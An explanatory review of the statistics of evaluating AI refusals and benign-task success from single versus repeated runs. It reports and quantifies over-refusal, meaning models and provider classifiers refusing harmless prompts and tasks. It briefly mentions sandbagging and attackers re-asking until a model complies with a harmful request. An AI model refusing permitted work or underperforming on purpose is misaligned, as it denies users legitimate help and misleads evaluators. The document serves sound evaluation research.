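# How reliable are single-run evaluations of AI refusals and benign task performance?

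## Refusals, benign tasks and what counts as one run

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, refuse some requests. Developers train them to do so when an answer could cause harm, and many providers add automatic filters that can stop a request before it reaches the model. To measure refusals, an evaluator sends a model a fixed set of prompts, labels each response as a refusal or not, and reports the share refused. Evaluations of ability work in much the same way, except that the evaluator sets tasks and reports the share solved. In both cases evaluators commonly send each prompt once, but the same model may refuse a prompt on one attempt and answer it on the next.

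In a study unrelated to refusals, *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave language models small probability puzzles in which two sources each send three reports about a hidden yes-or-no fact, and the model has to work out the probability of a yes. OpenAI's input filter rejected four of these puzzles before they reached GPT-6 Luna, although they contained nothing harmful. The researchers sent each of the four once more, and Luna answered them all. After that, they recorded rejections as refusals without retrying, and lost four of the 2,976 puzzles in the main experiment's plain condition. Nobody knows whether those four would also have gone through on a second attempt. The loss is too small to matter to that study, but an evaluator would have recorded four refusals from the first attempts at the original four puzzles and none from the second attempts.

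### How a model produces a response

A model builds its response one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, based on the prompt and the response so far. The software around the model turns these scores into probabilities, draws one token and adds it to the text. The same text should lead to the same probabilities, but the token drawn can vary from run to run.

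Temperature controls how much the draw can vary. If token i has the score z_i and the temperature is T, the token's probability is exp(z_i/T) divided by the sum of exp(z_j/T) over all tokens j. Suppose a response can start with only two tokens, one that opens an answer and one that opens a refusal, and the answer token's score is higher by 2. The refusal token then has a 12% chance at temperature 1, less than 2% at 0.5, and 27% at 2. The formula is undefined at zero, so the software by convention takes the most likely token every time (greedy decoding). This refusal should then never begin, though in practice even temperature zero does not guarantee identical responses.

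One draw can matter this much because each token becomes part of the input for the next. A response that opens with an apology will probably continue as a refusal. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, cites earlier work that found safety behaviour concentrated in the first few tokens of a response.

The random seed is the number that starts a random number generator. The same seed and the same probabilities produce the same draws, so a researcher who runs a model on their own hardware can in principle replay a response, or change the seed to get a new one. Evaluators who use a model through a commercial service often leave the sampling settings at the provider's defaults. Jordan did this on purpose because ordinary users get those settings.

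### Samples, runs, repeats and rewordings

A *sample* is one response by a model to one prompt. A *run* is one pass through a whole set of prompts or tasks, with one sample per item. A single-run evaluation has only one such pass. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, calls this single-shot testing and describes it as standard practice in safety benchmarks. A *repeat* is a further sample from the same model with the same prompt and settings. A *flip* is a change in the label between samples on the same prompt, such as from refused to complied.

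Larsen collected twenty responses to each of 876 harmful prompts from four small open models, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. Only the five responses at the same temperature are repeats of one another. Changing the temperature also changes the probabilities of different responses, so a switch between refusing and complying across temperatures may come from random sampling or from the changed probabilities.

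A *rewording* asks for the same thing in other words or in another format, and the change can be very slight. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) asked Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.1 to copy out a forty-digit number and then pick one of four fruits. The prompt showed the number with spaces between the digits and asked for it without them. Fable refused 44% of these requests, returning no text and a label that pointed to cybersecurity. It refused none when the prompt gave the number without spaces. The refusal rate for spaced numbers also depended on their length, and was 0.1% with 25 digits and 48% with 28.

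### Two rates and the zero they share

The *refusal rate* is the share of prompts that a model declines. Developers want it to be high on harmful prompts and low on benign ones, where a refusal is called an *over-refusal*. Neither rate means much alone, because a model that refuses everything scores perfectly on harmful prompts but is useless.

What counts as a refusal is not always obvious. Jordan counts offering to do a different task as a refusal, but doing the task in a different framing as compliance. The rubric in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) identifies refusals by the words a model uses to decline, so a response that only lectures or suggests something safer does not count. Many responses give some help and hold some back, and Larsen and Jordan both use a separate label for this partial compliance.

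The second measurement is the *success rate* on benign tasks, meaning tasks that are harmless in themselves, including harmless parts of a larger job. An evaluator can't interpret it without the refusal rate, because a refused task usually scores zero, exactly like a failed one. The relation is simple:

success rate = (1 − refusal rate) × success rate on the tasks attempted

A model that refuses 10% of the tasks and solves 80% of the rest scores 72%, the same as a model that refuses nothing and solves 72%. The first model is more able, but it may refuse a user's request.

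Gruber (2026), in *Decision Models as Rerankers*, tested how well models sort search results by relevance, using public benchmarks with harmless content. GPT-6 Luna refused 2.4% of the queries. Google's content filter blocked 6.8% of the queries meant for Gemini Decision 1 because of words in the passages to be sorted. Each refused or blocked query scored 0. If all queries count equally, even a perfect ranker behind that filter could score at most 0.932 out of 1, so the benchmark partly measured the filter.

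Refusals also lower scores on longer tasks. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) describes tasks that a model carries out in a computer terminal with no outside connection. Anthropic's safety classifier refused requests from Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 12 of them, ending the run each time, and the provider of GPT-6.1 Sol refused requests on 7, retries included. Most of these tasks concern system security. A reader who sees only the number of tasks solved would attribute these failures to a lack of skill.

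Some refusals seem to have little to do with safety. In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026), GPT-6 Luna Decisions, a version of the model that returns probabilities instead of text, refused 11.7% of the lists and questions it received. It refused 46% of the lists with random choices but fewer than 1% of the yes/no questions. When the researchers edited one refused request so that the list contained a passage that fitted the query, or a "none of the above" choice, the model answered. This looks more like a reaction to a question without a right answer than like caution, although the model gave no reason and the researchers varied only one request.

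Refused items can be left out of the score instead of being counted as zero, but this can bias which responses remain. Desyatirikov dropped refusals, which were unevenly distributed: the first round of requests produced between 78 and 177 of them, depending on the last digit of the number. The remaining responses were therefore a selected group, and under the rules fixed in advance the result had to count as inconclusive. Even when a model attempts a task, a low score may reflect either deliberate underperformance (sandbagging) or inability.

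### How over-refusal became measurable

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests whether models refuse safe requests, whereas most earlier safety testing checked whether they were too willing to help. It contains 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones on the surface, with 25 in each of ten types. When asked where to buy a can of coke, Meta's Llama 2 replied that it could not help with obtaining illegal substances. Other prompts are about how to kill time at an airport or build a weapon in Minecraft. A further 200 prompts are clearly unsafe near-copies of the safe ones ("kill a person" instead of "kill a Python process"), included to catch models that agree to everything. The team set the temperature to zero to make the responses deterministic, and labelled them by hand as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal.

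A set of 250 handwritten sentences is small, and newer models soon answered nearly all of it. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) therefore automated the writing for *OR-Bench*. They had one language model produce harmful requests and rewrite each into several harmless ones that still sound risky, then had three other models vote on whether the results were safe. The resulting 80,000 prompts include a hard subset of about 1,000, each rejected by at least three of the largest or newest models. The benchmark also has 600 toxic prompts to detect models that comply indiscriminately. Across 32 models from eight families, those that rejected more toxic prompts also tended to reject more safe ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

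These two benchmarks replaced anecdotes with a rate that developers could try to lower, but both score each prompt in isolation. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) object in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* that such scores miss cases where a model accepts one phrasing of a harmless request and rejects a close paraphrase. The scores also miss cases where a model refuses once but would have answered on a second attempt.

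### What stands behind a model's name

Evaluators usually report results by model, and often by *model family*, a group of models from one developer that share a line of training, such as Claude, GPT, Gemini, Llama or Qwen. But they test a model together with its *access path*, which is everything between the user and the model's weights (the numbers fixed by training). The access path includes the system prompt, a standing instruction that the developer or provider places before the user's text. In XSTest, Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe prompts with its original system prompt and 14% without it, using the same weights. Meta withdrew the system prompt after criticism of this kind.

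Refusals can also come from filters. Jordan distinguishes three sources of refusals. The provider's classifier may cut off a request before or during the model's response, the model may write a refusal itself, or a second filter may withhold the finished response. The provider's error codes show which one acted. Of 7,664 prompts from public benchmarks, the classifier in front of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 stopped 794 and the model itself refused 790, so half of the refusals a user would have seen did not come from the model.

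Counting classifier blocks as refusals can change how models compare. On the hard subset of OR-Bench, Opus 5 wrote refusals to 6.2% of the prompts, the lowest share among the six models that Jordan screened. The classifier blocked a further 17.4%. With both counted, Opus 5 refused 23.6% and falls to fourth place. This holds even if every block that the other providers made anywhere in the screen had fallen on this subset. A customer will care about the combined figure, while a researcher who studies what training does to a model needs the share of refusals that the model wrote.

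The family name is a poor guide for the same reason. Desyatirikov sent the digit-copying requests to two sibling models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and neither refused any. Even a single model's name may refer to different versions over time. Eight of the nine model names in Jordan's study carry no fixed version, so a later test under the same name measures whatever the provider is running by then.

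### What one run leaves open

A single run gives an evaluator one label per prompt, and a repeat may not give the same label. When Shao and colleagues sent four puzzles again, the new results did not match the first ones. Gruber, by contrast, found refusals that recurred on every retry. Jordan took the benign prompts that each model had refused and sent them four more times. Between 1.9% and 15.0% of these prompts, depending on the model, drew a mixture of refusals and answers. Jordan treats these shares as orders of magnitude only, because they change considerably depending on how responses that the two judges disagreed on are handled.

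A label can be perfectly repeatable and still depend on incidental details of the prompt's layout. In Gruber's tests, the refusals that persisted through every retry still changed when the passages came in a different order. In a pilot, GPT-6 Luna refused 19 of 300 queries about scientific claims in one request format and none of the same queries in two other formats.

The ranking of models would surely hold across runs where their refusal rates are far apart. *RefusalBench* (2026) found refusal rates from 0.6% to 94.9% on identical biology prompts, and no plausible number of flips could reverse a gap that large. The gaps on XSTest are now much smaller. In Jordan's screen, which took one sample per prompt, six current models wrote refusals to between 0.4% and 2.8% of XSTest's 250 safe prompts. That is between one and seven prompts, so a handful of flips would be enough to change the models'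 order.

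## What one response per prompt can show in theory

How far a few flips between refusal and answer can move a result depends on each prompt's refusal probability p, the share of refusals the model would give over a very long series of repeats. A single response is one random draw, a refusal with probability p and an answer otherwise. Most of what an evaluator can infer statistically about single runs follows from this probability model.

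### One draw from each prompt

Suppose an evaluator picks 200 prompts at random from a large pool. The model never refuses 120 of them (60%), always refuses 20 (10%), and refuses each of the other 60 (30%) one time in three. The true refusal rate is the average refusal probability, 0.10 × 1 + 0.30 × 1/3 = 0.20, or 20%.

A single run gives an unbiased estimate of this rate. If a refusal scores 1 and an answer scores 0, the expected score on each prompt is its refusal probability, p. The expected average across all prompts is therefore the average p, whether the evaluator samples each prompt once or fifty times. Extra samples reduce the variance of the estimate.

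A single response gives little information about how often the model refuses a particular prompt. After one refusal, a 95% confidence bound excludes only values of p below 5%, and after one answer it excludes only values above 95%. A run of the example will produce about 40 refusals. About 20 will come from prompts that the model always refuses and 20 from prompts that it answers two times out of three, but the record won't show which are which. If the evaluator reruns the set, about 13 of the 40 refused prompts will get an answer, and about 13 of the 160 answered prompts will get a refusal. The two runs will therefore differ on about 27 prompts, or 13% of the set. In general, two samples from the same prompt differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is highest when p is one half.

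The total number of refusals changes much less between runs than the individual labels do, because flips in opposite directions cancel. In the example, two runs typically differ by only about five refusals. A single label also matches the model's more frequent behaviour on 90% of the prompts, close to the 92.5% that Larsen measured for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on harmful prompts.

### Data noise and prediction noise

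A measured refusal rate can miss the truth for two reasons. The evaluator may have picked prompts that attract more refusals than another equally good set would, or the model may have refused more often than usual on the prompts it got. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these *data noise* and *prediction noise*. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, had already applied the underlying rule, the law of total variance, to language models. For N prompts with K samples each, it gives:

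variance of the score = [variance of p across prompts + (average of p(1 − p)) / K] / N

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and p(1 − p) is the variance of a single refuse-or-answer draw. It is zero for prompts that the model always or never refuses, so in the example only the 60 undecided prompts contribute to it:

data variance = 0.6 × (0 − 0.2)² + 0.1 × (1 − 0.2)² + 0.3 × (1/3 − 0.2)² = 0.093

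prediction variance = 0.3 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 0.067

Dividing each variance by 200 and taking the square root gives the standard error, the typical distance between estimate and truth. The standard error is 2.2 percentage points for data noise and 1.8 for prediction noise. The total is 2.8 points because the variances add, not the standard errors. With five samples per prompt, the prediction variance shrinks to a fifth and the total standard error falls to 2.3 points. Five times as many responses cut the total error by less than a fifth, and no number of repeats can bring it below 2.2 points.

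For yes-or-no labels, the two variances always add up to r(1 − r), where r is the overall rate (here 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16). An evaluator can therefore calculate the total from a single run, but not how much each variance contributes. Suppose one model always refuses a fifth of the prompts and never refuses the rest, while another has a one-in-five chance of refusing any prompt. A single run can't distinguish them, because both will score about 20% with the same standard error of 2.8 points. A second run would give identical results for the consistent model, but would differ from the first on about 32% of the prompts for the erratic one. Users who retry a refused prompt will usually get an answer from the erratic model, but never from the consistent one.

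Which noise matters depends on what the evaluator wants to know. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, performance on the questions in a benchmark, from *generalized accuracy*, performance on the wider population of similar questions. The same distinction applies to refusals. If the evaluator wants the refusal rate on only these 200 prompts, only prediction noise counts, and a single run has a standard error of 1.8 points. Most readers of a benchmark want the refusal rate on prompts of this kind in general, for which the standard error is 2.8 points.

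Evaluators who repeat prompts can still get the standard error wrong by treating all the responses as independent. With five samples of each prompt, the example yields 1,000 responses, and the formula for 1,000 independent draws gives a standard error of 1.3 points. The correct figure is 2.3 points for new prompts and 0.8 points for these prompts. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems, under two prompt templates. Intervals calculated by pooling the responses were typically about half as wide as they should be for new problems and about twice as wide for the problems in the set.

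The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, here from 14.5% to 25.5%. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent draws approximately follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluators should not use this approximation with fewer than a few hundred data points, so 200 prompts is a borderline case. If the model refuses nothing, the formula gives a standard error of zero and the approximation fails completely.

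Setting the temperature to zero, as the XSTest team did, may remove prediction noise, but Miller advises against it unless the evaluator wants to study the model at that temperature. Suppose that in the example the first token decides whether the model refuses. At temperature zero, the model would answer every prompt that it normally refuses one time in three. The measured refusal rate would drop from 20% to 10% and the standard error from 2.8 to 2.1 percentage points, so the evaluator would get a more precise estimate of a rate that doesn't apply to users at normal settings. Lowering the temperature can also turn prediction noise into data noise, which repeated runs cannot reduce. In Miller's example of a true-or-false test with success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, greedy decoding rounds each probability to 0 or 1 and triples the data variance.

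### Rewordings and related prompts

So far each prompt has stood for one request in one wording. Suppose the evaluator instead chooses N topics, writes M wordings of each, and takes K samples of each wording. The variance now has three parts:

variance = topic/N + wording/(NM) + sampling/(NMK)

Here *topic* is the variance between topics after averaging over their wordings, *wording* is the variance between wordings of the same topic, and *sampling* is the average of p(1 − p). Only the sampling term contains K, so sending one phrasing a thousand times shows almost exactly how the model treats that phrasing but not how it treats the others.

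Suppose that 0.060 of the example's data variance of 0.093 comes from topics and 0.033 from wording. Five samples of one wording of each of the 200 topics give a standard error of 2.3 points, as before. One sample of each of five wordings per topic uses the same number of responses and gives 2.0 points. With the topics and the total number of responses fixed, the sampling term is the same for both designs, but the wording term shrinks as the number of wordings per topic, M, grows. New wordings therefore do at least as well as repeated samples, assuming that they really ask for the same thing and that writing them takes no extra effort.

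The formula also assumes that each topic has its own wordings. Often all the prompts share a template or a system prompt, so the wording effect shifts every label in the same direction. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) separates out this shared effect and divides it only by the number of templates, because adding items does not average it out. If refusal rates vary by 2 points from one reasonable template to another, then with 10,000 prompts and one template, the usual formula gives a standard error of 0.4 points, but the error for templates in general is still 2.0. Adding prompts narrows the interval around the result for that template, which may not be typical.

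Responses to different wordings of one topic are also correlated. If the model refuses one way of asking how to kill a Python process, it is more likely to refuse another. Such a group of prompts is called a *cluster*, and the usual correction is the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between labels within a cluster. In the example with five wordings, ρ is 0.060/0.16 = 0.375, so the design effect is 2.5. The 1,000 responses therefore give only as much precision as 400 independent ones, and the standard error is 2.0 percentage points instead of the 1.3 calculated by assuming independence.

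The correction for grouped questions ranges from trivial to large on real benchmarks. Using Anthropic's models, Miller found that it multiplied the standard error by 1.1 on RACE-H, a reading test; by 1.9 on MGSM, which has the same school mathematics problems in many languages; and by 3.0 on DROP, where many questions share a passage. XSTest's safe prompts are also grouped, into ten types. If labels within a type had a correlation of just 0.1, the design effect would be 3.4. For conclusions about further types of prompt, the 250 prompts would then be equivalent to about 74 independent ones.

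The simplest remedy is to treat the topic as the unit of analysis. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) tested whether further training had changed models' behaviour, using 30 questions on each of two traits and six paraphrases of each question. To calculate the error, Kaplan repeatedly drew questions at random, keeping each question's paraphrases together. The 180 prompts on a trait thus counted as 30 independent questions, each measured more accurately than a single wording would allow.

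### How to spend a fixed number of responses

An evaluator who can afford 1,000 responses could send the 200 prompts five times each, or send 1,000 different prompts once. The five-sample design has a standard error of 2.3 points and the single run has one of 1.3. The reason is visible in the formula. If T is the total number of responses, then N = T/K, and the variance becomes

(K × data variance + prediction variance) / T

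which rises with every additional repeat. The same short derivation appears, for another statistic, in *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026). A single run is therefore the best design for estimating a general refusal rate, provided that new prompts are free and the evaluator can get as many as needed.

They are rarely free. Somebody has to write each prompt and check that it really is harmless. Zhou and colleagues add this cost to the calculation and find that the best number of samples per prompt is

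K* = √[(prediction variance × cost of a prompt) / (data variance × cost of a response)]

In the refusal example, five samples per prompt are best when a prompt costs 35 times as much as a response, which is plausible for handwritten prompts and cheap models. For the programming problems, five are best at a ratio of about 88, because the models were more consistent there. The exact number of samples matters little. If a programming problem cost about 880 times as much as a response, keeping to five samples would widen the interval by only 1.3%.

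Zhou and colleagues also calculated that unlimited repeats would narrow the interval by 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. The 24% in the refusal example is close to the higher figure. Their figures come from one benchmark at a temperature of 0.3, and repeats would probably help more at higher temperatures. Even so, a few repeats are mainly useful for finding out whether more would help. Zhou and colleagues recommend two or three runs as a pilot, because without repeats nobody can separate the two kinds of noise or calculate the error for the fixed set of problems.

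Messing tested such budgets on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models whose answer key shows how far off each estimate is. A plan based on a small pilot spent its budget on new questions until it had used all 200, and then on other wordings. Sending every question three times in one wording produced 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of that plan. A design with one wording and no repeats stopped improving once the questions ran out, and at large budgets it had about twice the error of the pilot-based plan. Varying the wording helped even though wording accounted for only 2.7% of the variance when Messing measured it on all 200 questions in four wordings. Small changes of wording can matter a great deal for refusals, so the case for varying it should be at least as strong there.

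If the evaluator cares only about a fixed set of prompts, there is no data noise, and repeats are the only way to reduce the remaining error. They help most on the undecided prompts. The classical rule, Neyman allocation, gives each prompt a number of samples proportional to the standard deviation of its label, √[p(1 − p)]. If the evaluator in the example knew in advance which 60 prompts were undecided, sampling each of the other 140 once and using the remaining 860 responses on those 60 would lower the standard error from 0.8 points to 0.5.

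In practice the evaluator has to find the undecided prompts first, and a small pilot is bad at this. Two samples of a prompt with p = 1/3 give the same label five times in nine, so more than half of such prompts would look settled. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) keeps every task and varies only the number of repeats. It cites earlier work in which noise from a small pilot made this kind of allocation worse than equal repeats for all, so its method pools the pilot evidence across tasks. The framework in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) repeats selected tasks and bounds the error by how often the runs disagree, so it can report a narrower interval when repeats mostly agree.

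### Rare refusals and clean results

A model can have an acceptable average rate and still sometimes fail badly on a few prompts. If the model refuses a prompt with probability p, the chance that K samples contain no refusal is (1 − p)^K. With p = 1/3, one sample misses the refusal 67% of the time and five samples miss it 13% of the time. With p = 1%, five samples miss it 95% of the time.

The same formula gives the number of samples without an event needed to conclude, with 95% confidence, that p is below 1%. If p were 1%, the probability of seeing no events in K samples would be (0.99)^K, which first falls below 0.05 at K = 299. The *rule of three* approximates the 95% upper bound on p as 3/K after K samples without an event. Doctors have used it for decades to judge treatments with no complications so far. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential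 sampling design* (2026) traces the warning behind the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who stressed in 1983 that zero observed events do not imply zero risk.

If the 299 samples are all repeats of one prompt, the bound applies to that prompt. If each comes from a different prompt drawn at random, the bound applies to the average rate across the pool, and some prompts in the pool may still be refused every time. Repeating prompts is a poor way to find these. Suppose the model always refuses 1% of the pool and never refuses the rest. A single run over 300 prompts has a 5% chance of missing all the refused prompts, while five samples of each of 60 prompts have a 55% chance, because the four repeats of each prompt add no information. If every prompt instead had a 1% chance of refusal, both designs would be equally likely to miss the refusals. Spreading the same number of samples over more prompts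 is never worse for detecting whether a behaviour occurs at all.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this arithmetic to the opposite failure, in which a model gives a harmful answer when it should refuse. AdvBench, a common set of harmful prompts, has 520 items. A model that gives harmful answers 1% of the time would have only a 0.5% chance of passing all of them, so a clean result is strong evidence against a rate that high. At a rate of 0.1%, that chance rises to 59%. Bringing it below 5% takes 2,995 prompts, more than any of the eight test suites Kaur examined contains. Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are large enough to detect common failures but far too small to detect rare, catastrophic ones. These numbers all assume independent prompts, and clustering makes a misleading clean result more likely.

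Kaur also shows how reports can confuse the share of prompts that produce harmful responses with the share of responses that are harmful. For Claude 2, Anthropic tested 328 harmful prompts with five samples each, and reported that four prompts had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. That puts the share of such prompts between 0.3% and 3.1% with 95% confidence. But users receive individual responses, and Anthropic did not report how many of the 1,640 samples were harmful, so readers cannot calculate the share of harmful responses. For one of the four prompts, about half the samples were bad, so a single run would have missed that prompt about half the time.

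The Clopper-Pearson interval, the standard exact interval for small counts, is calculated from the binomial distribution without a normal approximation. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that its lower bound stays at zero until the behaviour has appeared at least once, which can take a very large number of samples. If the behaviour never appears in a run, an evaluator can therefore state how common it could be at most, but not whether the model ever shows it.

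### Comparing two models on the same prompts

Evaluators mostly want to know which of two models refuses less. The obvious method is to calculate each model's rate and standard error separately and combine the errors. This wastes information when both models received the same prompts. A *paired comparison* takes the difference between the models on each prompt and averages those differences. Its variance per prompt is

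variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

When the models tend to refuse the same prompts, the covariance is positive and the paired error is smaller than the unpaired one. Miller calls this a "free" reduction in variance because it requires no additional responses.

Wang illustrates the gain with two models that each solve about half of the 164 programming tasks in HumanEval. The table shows how large a difference between two models must be to count as significant at the 5% level, next to the same calculation for the refusal example. The refusal example assumes that the second model has the same refusal probability as the first on each prompt, so any difference in their results is due to chance.

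| Comparison | HumanEval, 164 tasks (Wang) | Refusal example, 200 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one sample | 11 points | 7.8 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over repeats | 8 points | 6.4 points (five samples) |
| Paired, one sample | 8 points | 5.1 points |
| Paired, averaged over repeats | 2–4 points | 2.3 points (five samples) |

Repeats help much more in the paired comparison than in estimating a single model's rate. When the same prompts are difficult for both models, data noise affects both scores alike and cancels out of the difference. Prediction noise doesn't cancel, because each model's responses are sampled independently, so the two prediction variances add. In the refusal example, only prediction noise remains, so five samples per prompt cut the error in the difference by more than half, but cut the error in a single model's rate by less than a fifth.

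Wang found that real models are often close to this situation. Across many benchmarks and more than 100,000 pairs of models, paired prediction noise usually exceeded paired data noise. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half that from prediction noise. The balance depends on temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, prediction noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise dominated at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. The same balance may not hold for refusals, because all of these benchmarks score answers as correct or incorrect and Wang did not correct for clusters. Two developers may also train their models to refuse quite different things, and then less of the data noise would cancel.

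Wang's rule of thumb for evaluators with only one sample per prompt is that the standard error of the paired difference is about the same as that of one model's score. For the refusal example, the rule gives 2.8 points and the exact calculation gives 2.6.

An evaluation will miss a true difference of exactly 1.96 standard errors, the threshold for significance, about half the time. For an 80% chance of detection, the true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors. In Miller's example with 198 questions, the smallest difference detectable with 80% probability is 13.2 points with one sample per question and 7.5 points with ten. Kaplan used the same standard and found that the smallest change in refusal rate detectable with 35 harmful requests was between 11 and 23 points. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions. The requirement is even harder to meet when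 rates are low. Kaur estimates that an unpaired comparison with 250 prompts, as in XSTest, would detect a fall from 1% to 0.5% only 15% of the time, and that an 80% chance would take about 3,700 prompts for each model.

With enough repeats, however, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. Wang gives the example of two models, one with a 60% chance of answering each question in a set correctly and the other with a 61% chance. Unlimited repeats would prove that the second model is better on that set, though few users would notice the difference. An evaluator should therefore decide beforehand how large a difference matters.

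When refusals are few, a paired comparison of two models reduces to counting the prompts on which they differ. In Jordan's screen, the model that refused least declined one of XSTest's safe prompts, and the model that refused most declined seven. If the one prompt is among the seven, the models differ on six prompts, all in the same direction. The sign test then gives a p-value of 0.03, the probability that six fair coin tosses would all land the same way. If the one prompt is not among the seven, the split is seven to one and the p-value is 0.07. Even the widest gap among the six models is therefore borderline significant, before any correction for picking the most extreme of fifteen possible pairs.

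## Experiments that send the same request many times

Random flips can distort a single run more when a model refuses more of the prompts only some of the time, and counting those prompts requires repeated samples. Larsen repeated 876 harmful prompts, all direct requests from the public benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench. The four models have 7 to 12 billion parameters, and each gave five responses per prompt at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1), for a total of 70,080 responses. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Larsen first published the results in December 2025 and revised the analysis in October 2026.

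### How many prompts flip

Larsen's *stability index* for a prompt is the share of its responses that carry the most common label:

stability index = responses with the most common label / all responses

Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, for example, refused one request for a copyrighted passage ten times, gave partial help seven times and complied three times, so the prompt's index is 10/20 = 0.5. An index of 1 means all 20 labels agree. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if its index is below 0.8, meaning fewer than 16 of the 20 labels agree. The *flip rate* is the share of prompts whose responses received at least two different labels.

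Over all 20 responses, which were sampled at different temperatures, the flip rate was 18% for Google's Gemma 3 12B and 26% to 28% for the other three models. Only 7% to 12% of the prompts were unstable, so more than half of those that flipped had at most four unusual labels out of 20. Depending on the model, 5% to 12% of the prompts flipped among the five responses at temperature 0, and 13% to 24% flipped at temperature 1.

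The least stable prompts were mostly requests for copyrighted text, such as song lyrics or passages from books. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword, so the categories are rough, but the pattern makes sense. A model can quote two lines of a song and summarise the rest, whereas there is less middle ground in a request to build a bomb. Prompts with obviously dangerous words were slightly more stable (correlation 0.18). A benchmark's flip rate therefore probably depends a good deal on its mix of topics.

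### What the flip rate counts

The flip rate also depends on the number of samples per prompt. If a model gives an unusual label 5% of the time, five samples have a 23% chance of including at least one, and twenty samples have a 64% chance. A study with 100 samples per prompt would therefore find a higher flip rate than a smaller study of the same models.

A switch between refusal and partial compliance also counts as a flip. Larsen tested how much this matters by merging labels. The average flip rate across the four models was 24.9% with three labels, 17.8% when partial compliance counted as compliance, and 11.4% when it counted as refusal. The last figure is the most relevant for anyone worried about harmful answers, because it is the share of prompts with which a model fully complied at least once but not every time.

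Some flips come from the judge. At temperature 0, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B wrote identical text under all five seeds for 154 prompts, yet the judge gave mixed labels to nine of them. At least 9 of this model's 81 flips at temperature 0 were therefore judge errors. If the judge was equally inconsistent on the other 722 prompts, it could have caused around 50 of the 81 flips in total. The same check on Llama found mixed labels for one of 643 prompts, so the problem may be much smaller there.

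### One response against the majority

Larsen's 92.5% agreement for Llama is the rate at which single responses matched the majority of all 20 responses to the same prompt, pooled over temperatures. Larsen calls the majority label the "ground truth", but it is the model's most frequent behaviour in this sample and doesn't show whether the model should have refused. For an evenly split prompt, the label depends on chance.

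The 92.5% figure also adds little to the stability index. The index is defined as the chance that a response picked from the 20 has the most common label, so 92.5% is Llama's average index with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, as in this part of the study. With Claude as the judge, Llama's average index was 94.4%.

The comparison also overstates the reliability of single responses, because each one helps determine the majority it is checked against. Suppose a model refuses a prompt exactly half the time. A new response would have a 50% chance of matching any label fixed in advance. But a response picked from a set of five will match that set's majority 69% of the time on average, or 59% for a set of 20.

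Most benchmarks use a single temperature. The table shows how often one response, or the majority of three, matched the majority of all five responses that Llama gave at the same temperature.

| Responses used | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 98.7% | 95.1% | 92.8% | 90.3% |
| Three | 99.7% | 97.4% | 96.0% | 94.8% |

These figures also limit how often two single runs can differ. At temperature 1, a response differs from its prompt's majority label 9.7% of the time, so two runs must get different labels on 13% to 19% of prompts, depending on how the minority labels are spread. At temperature 0, they get different labels on about 2% to 3% of prompts.

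The first version of the study recommended at least three samples per prompt, because three matched the majority 95% of the time with all temperatures pooled. In the revised analysis, one sample is enough to match the majority more than 97% of the time at temperature 0, and three are enough at 0.3, but three are too few at 0.7 and 1. Larsen says that the higher temperatures need all five, but the data can't show whether five are enough, because the majority was calculated from those same five samples. The paper's discussion and conclusion still repeat the original recommendation.

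Agreement on individual prompts matters mainly for knowing how a model responds to particular requests, and less for estimating its overall refusal rate.

Larsen also concludes that attackers could exploit the flips by asking again until the model complies. Of 3,504 combinations of prompt and model, 454 produced full compliance at least once, and the median combination among these took an expected two attempts to get full compliance. But this means the model complied about half the time in the median case, so it was not a prompt that the model usually refuses. Where a model complied once in 20 responses, an attacker would need about 20 attempts on average.

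All four models are small by the standards of 2026, and larger ones may behave differently. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) overstates the study's findings when it cites them as showing that models "frequently alternate" between refusing and complying.

### Why temperature zero still varies

At temperature 0, where the seed should make no difference, Llama gave identical responses under all five seeds for only 73% of Larsen's prompts, and Qwen 2.5 for only 18%.

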